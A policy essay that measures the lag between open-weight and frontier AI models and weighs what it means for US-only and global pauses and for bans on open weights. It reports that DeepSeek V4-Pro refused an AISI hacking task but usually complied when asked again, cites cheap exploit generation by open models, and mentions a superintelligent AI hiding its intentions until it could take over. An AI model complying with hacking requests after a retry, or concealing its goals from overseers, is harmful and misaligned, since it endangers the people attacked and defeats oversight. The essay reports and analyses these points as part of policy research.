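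In 2024 "pretty far behind" was a fair description of China. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek-V3, released that December, only matched a model Anthropic had released 9.8 months earlier. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, told a US House committee in 2025 that DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the state of the art. The closest open competitor in 2024 was an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka puts only 71 days behind. Meta is based in California, so even a Californian ban could have covered it.

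DeepSeek published R1 less than a month after V3. R1 was a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind. Some of the apparent drop in the gap, from almost ten months to a little over four, comes from using different indices. But DeepSeek had also switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies, as Lambert points out in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. A lead of many months can therefore shrink quickly when the leaders find a new method that others can reproduce.

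R1 was an obvious occasion for PauseAI to revisit its claim about China. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US seems to have published a prominent response, though either may have commented on social media.

Other measurements of general ability give somewhat longer lags than Raschka's. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

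Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data from the evaluation group METR. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. This length has doubled about every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But followers move quickly partly because they can copy what the leaders have already found, and that advantage disappears once they draw level.

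Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Estimates for Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of K3.1 Pro, differ in a similar way: Raschka puts the lag at 95 days, and Lambert guessed three to five months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated at least four months and probably six, because he expected the model to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

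### The lag in cybersecurity

General ability differs from dangerous ability, and two groups have measured the lag in cybersecurity separately. Britain's AI Security Institute published its results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

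The institute also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also warns that open models may not match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

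In October, Barry compared GLM-5.3, the next version, with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability and found that it lagged by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This does not show that the gap had widened since July, because the two groups used different tests.

All these figures compare open models with public closed models, but the companies have better ones in house. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated from a METR chart that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. Epoch AI equates eight points on its own index with about four months. If the two scales are comparable, five points would be about two and a half months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would be five or six months behind the true frontier rather than three.

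### If only the United States stops

Suppose American companies are T months of work from the dangerous level, and the followers are L months behind them. If the United States bans further work and the followers keep to the pace the Americans had set, someone reaches that level after T + L months instead of T. The pause therefore delays the danger by L months, whatever T is. The lag is currently between three and ten months, depending on the test.

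The followers might not keep that pace, however. If they work at a fraction s of it, they need (L + T)/s months. Take a danger that is two years away and a lag of three months:

- At the same pace, the followers arrive after 27 months, a delay of three.
- At half the pace, they arrive after 54 months, a delay of 30.
- At 1.25 times the pace, they arrive after about 22 months, sooner than the Americans would have.

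Doubling the lag to six months adds only three months to the first delay and six to the second. PauseAI's claim therefore depends more on how fast other countries would move without American companies to follow than on how far behind they are.

There are reasons to expect open-model developers to slow down during a pause. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks it is further behind in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, than in the later stages. If American companies kept selling their existing models during a pause, other developers could keep distilling those models until they reached the frozen frontier, but would then have no stronger model to learn from. Fist says DeepSeek relied heavily on American technology, which the United States could try to withhold through the chip controls PauseAI proposes.

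On the other hand, Lambert describes Kimi K3 as the work of a laboratory that is good at making ordinary improvements to data, algorithms and model design. Such a laboratory would probably keep making progress on its own. Researchers and investors might also leave a country that had banned their work. In the example above, the followers need to speed up by only about 13% to cancel the delay. Nobody has measured s, because the leaders have never stopped.

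A ban in California alone would be even weaker. Amazon is based in Washington State and was about six months behind with Ergo, and Californian companies could move their training elsewhere. PauseAI discusses neither problem.

PauseAI does not expect the United States to pause alone for long. It argues that a government that sees uncontrollable AI as a danger to its own people will treat foreign AI as a national security issue and work to stop other countries too. This is plausible, but the timing is tight. Not counting negotiations, two of the treaties PauseAI lists as precedents took months or years to come into force after signing began: more than eight months for the Outer Space Treaty, signed in 1967, and more than four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. With a lag of ten months, as in late 2024, the United States might have had time to bring China into at least an informal agreement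 before Chinese models passed the frozen frontier. With a lag of three months, it probably would not, unless the followers slowed down a great deal.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who does not speak for PauseAI, treats the lag between frontier and open models as warning time. Alexander puts the lag at about six months and expects it to stay there. If the leading companies learned to control their own models, which he admits nobody yet knows how to do, they would have those six months to warn everyone and prepare before equally capable open models appeared. A ban in the United States alone would give up that warning, because the lag would only delay the next generation of models until developers abroad caught up. Those developers would then be the first to see what the new models can do, and they would have no obligation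 to warn anyone.

### If every country stops

The lag would matter much less under a treaty that covered every capable developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay public and people would keep fine-tuning it, but nobody could legally train a much stronger model.

Public models could still improve past the level of the best open model on the day the pause began. A company might release the weights of a closed model it had already trained, or a thief might steal and publish them. People could also distil closed models into open ones. PauseAI's limit on capability might make that illegal, but the training runs would be small and hard to detect.

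In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Developers made those small models while the frontier was still advancing, so the trend might slow under a pause. Even so, it would be safest to assume that people will eventually be able to run models at home that match the best closed model at the start of a pause.

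This means the treaty must take effect while the best model anyone has trained, not just the best open model, is still below the dangerous level, with enough margin to allow for cheap improvements. Elmore's 2024 argument for pausing early was about people who break the treaty, but it applies equally to people who break no rules.

A global pause would also leave much ordinary harm in place. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again. A full run at the simulated company network cost about $1.19 with that model, against $85 with a comparable closed one. A treaty on training would not take these models away from criminals, but it would give defenders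 more time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models, because a stronger generation would not arrive a few months later.

### Whether a pause needs a ban on open weights

Some people who want to stop frontier training would leave open models alone. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) takes this position. danielms works for a company that serves open models and so has a commercial interest in the question. danielms most fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. danielms argues that current open models are not intelligent enough to do this and cannot work for long enough without help, and that developers outside the leading companies lack the enormous computing power that research and training need.

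The point about ability will not hold for long if training continues, because open models reach the level of today's closed ones within months. A global pause would preserve it if the closed models could not yet improve themselves when the pause began. The point about computing power will last longer, since people who download a model's weights don't get any chips with them. It works well against hobbyists and criminals, but less well against Moonshot or a government, which may have enough chips to try and which a partial pause would leave free.

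Alexander makes a similar point in explaining why open models worry him less than they once did. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's plan to be open because he imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone build a leading laboratory. He now writes that people can use an open model but cannot improve on it. That is a little too strong, since fine-tuning can improve a model, but it is right about the large training runs that PauseAI wants to stop.

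The campaign for open weights has grown much larger since Elmore protested outside Meta's office. On 24 July 2026, a week after Kimi K3 came out, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and more than thirty other companies and organisations published a letter urging the US government to support open-weight models. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

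The letter's signatories argue that universities, public bodies and companies can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, which makes AI cheaper and keeps a few firms from controlling the market. According to InternetUA's *Після успіху китайської Kimi K3 техногіганти закликали США підтримати відкриті ШІ-моделі* (2026), they accept that a model is harder to control after publication, but say that independent researchers can find its weaknesses faster. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. PauseAI and PauseAI US seem to have said as little about the letter as they did about R1.

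Most of these benefits do not conflict with a pause. A university could still inspect Kimi K3, and a hospital could still run it on its own computers. But the signatories want faster innovation and a lasting American lead, and a pause would end the supply of stronger models, both open and closed. Nvidia would also lose sales if nobody could train such models.

Alexander is neutral about a ban and reports that most AI safety organisations have also stayed "quietly neutral". He doubts that open weights can last, but thinks campaigning against them now would use up all the movement's goodwill and still fail. He argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after one, so criminals who use open models for hacking or a small biological attack will provoke a ban without campaigners' help. He thinks campaigners should save their influence for the danger of a superintelligent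 AI planning to take over, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready and governments would have no early disaster to react to.

This would give PauseAI a reason to keep its demand narrow. But the plan relies on small disasters coming before large ones. Alexander concedes that attempts at bioterrorism are rare and AI progress is fast, so AI might go from making an attack twice as deadly to making one a thousand times as deadly without any attack in between. A ban passed after the first attack would also leave every published copy of the model in circulation, including the attacker's.
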